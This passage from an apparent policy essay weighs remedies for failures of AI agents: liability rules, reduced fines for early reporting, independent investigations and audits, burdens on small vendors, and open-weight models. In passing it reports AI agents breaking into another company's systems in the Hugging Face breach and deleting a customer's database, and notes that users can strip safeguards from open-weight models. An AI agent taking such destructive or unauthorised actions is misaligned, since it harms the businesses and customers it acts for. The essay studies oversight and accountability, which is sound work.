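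Liability can also discourage vendors from looking for failures. If courts hold a vendor responsible only for faults it knew about, it can reduce its liability by not monitoring. Courts or legislators could avoid this by holding vendors responsible for faults that a reasonable vendor would have detected. A vendor that kept no logs for an agent with access to payments would then be in a worse legal position than one that monitored carefully and missed a fault.

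Protection for early reporting addresses the fear of punishment more directly. Suppose a failure carries a $1 million fine and outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering it. Staying silent costs the company $200,000 on average, while reporting costs $1 million. Cutting the fine to $100,000 for companies that report promptly would make reporting cheaper than staying silent.

A careless company could treat the smaller fine as permission to cause harm. To reduce that risk, regulators could limit the protection to fines, leave victims free to claim compensation, and withdraw it from companies that fail to fix a fault they have reported. Pilots report their own mistakes in large numbers under limited immunity, which is some evidence that this kind of protection encourages reporting, but nobody has tested such a rule on AI companies.

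Giving vendors credit for failures they stop in time would also help. *Deviant Machines* argues that an adequate reporting system must count contained cases as well as failures. A vendor that reported 300 failures but stopped 290 of them before they did harm would then look better than one that reported 20 and stopped none.

### Independent investigations and audits

An investigation looks into one incident after it happens, while an audit routinely checks a company's measures. Both give outsiders information that doesn't depend entirely on the vendor.

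Outside investigators can find what a company has missed or left out. *Deviant Machines* reports that a dataset from the research group Transluce moved the earliest known agent activity from May back to March, two months before any incident that companies had disclosed, and possibly to November 2025. An investigator's independence also depends on who sets the terms. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI chose the period that METR and Redwood Research could examine. For the most serious incidents, it would be better for a public body to choose the investigators and the scope.

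Companies can reasonably object that investigators might leak trade secrets or expose weaknesses that other attackers could use. Giving investigators confidential access and publishing only a summary would reduce this risk. Investigations also take skilled people's time, so they make sense when an agent breaks into another company's systems but not every time one issues a wrong refund.

Demand for audits is low. Pratt reports that, of the services offered by firms that check AI systems, clients request monitoring after deployment least. At a workshop he describes, 52% of attendees named low demand as one of the biggest gaps in the field. Asked what would help most, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation and 41% chose greater transparency, including incident reporting. Many attendees work in the field and would gain from more demand, so the poll is better evidence of what auditors want than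 of what would reduce harm.

Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* says that auditors often struggle to get access to the systems and documents they need. An auditor who only reads a company's policies could miss a broken alarm. In a better audit, the auditor would plant a harmless failure and time the response, restore a backup, and send a complaint as a stranger to see whether anyone answers.

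The most serious problem is that the audited company usually pays the auditor. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. A regulator could instead collect a fee from every large vendor and assign the auditors itself. Partnership on AI recommends that auditors' professional associations vet their members, investigate complaints and expel those who break the rules.

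Such associations need to agree on what an audit is. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, believes that relying on market incentives instead of regulation will require shared definitions and practices, according to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*. Without them, vendors could hire whichever auditor sets the easiest test.

### Which remedies would burden small vendors most?

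Audits would probably burden small vendors most, because much of the cost is the same whatever the company's size. A $50,000 audit would cost 5% of annual revenue for a vendor with revenue of $1 million, but 0.005% for one with revenue of $1 billion.

Procurement rules can also take up a lot of a small vendor's time. If 40 customers each send it a different questionnaire that takes ten hours to complete, one employee spends ten working weeks answering them. A common standard would let the vendor answer once, so it is the remedy most likely to help small companies, provided that large ones don't design it to fit their own systems.

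The cost of liability is less predictable, because a small vendor may never face a claim, but a single large claim could bankrupt it and leave the victim with little compensation. Insurance could spread that risk if affordable cover exists. Early-report protection and independent investigations should cost small vendors less, since they apply only after something has gone wrong.

Exempting every small vendor would be a mistake, because a five-person company's agent can delete a customer's whole database, just as a large company's can. Rules could instead depend on what the agent can do. A vendor whose agent only drafts product descriptions might need no audit, while one whose agent moves money might need a short test of its controls for stopping the agent and recovering from failures.

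A lack of money can't be the only obstacle to openness. Two small companies, Writer and AI21 Labs, ranked second and third in the transparency index, above Google and OpenAI. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that declined to take part.

### The limits set by open-weight models

All these remedies depend on a vendor that can act. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can run a copy on their own computers. The developer can't see what those copies do, stop them or replace a faulty version. Users can also remove the safeguards fairly easily, according to the Singapore Consensus. In July 2026, the Singapore Consensus put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones.

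Stricter duties on vendors could therefore push some users towards models that nobody monitors. This is a reason to keep the duties affordable, but not to abandon them. Someone who wants to commit fraud will avoid monitoring, but a shop that wants correct refunds has good reason to keep logs and backups, whichever model it uses. Many businesses also use open-weight models through a hosting company or product vendor, which can monitor and stop an agent even if the model's developer can't.

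Developers of open-weight models can still supply logging and monitoring software with the model, switch it on by default, warn users about known faults and accept reports from outsiders. IBM disclosed all seven kinds of information about post-release monitoring for an open-weight model, while Alibaba and DeepSeek disclosed none for theirs. Openness therefore doesn't explain the difference in disclosure, although Partnership on AI's 2026 report finds that practical difficulties reduce reporting on the effects of open models.

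Recovery, as in the PocketOS case, depends mainly on the hosting company's delays and backups. These work equally well whether the agent runs on a closed model or an open-weight one with its safeguards removed. Governments worried about agents that no vendor controls could therefore start with the companies that store data and transfer money.
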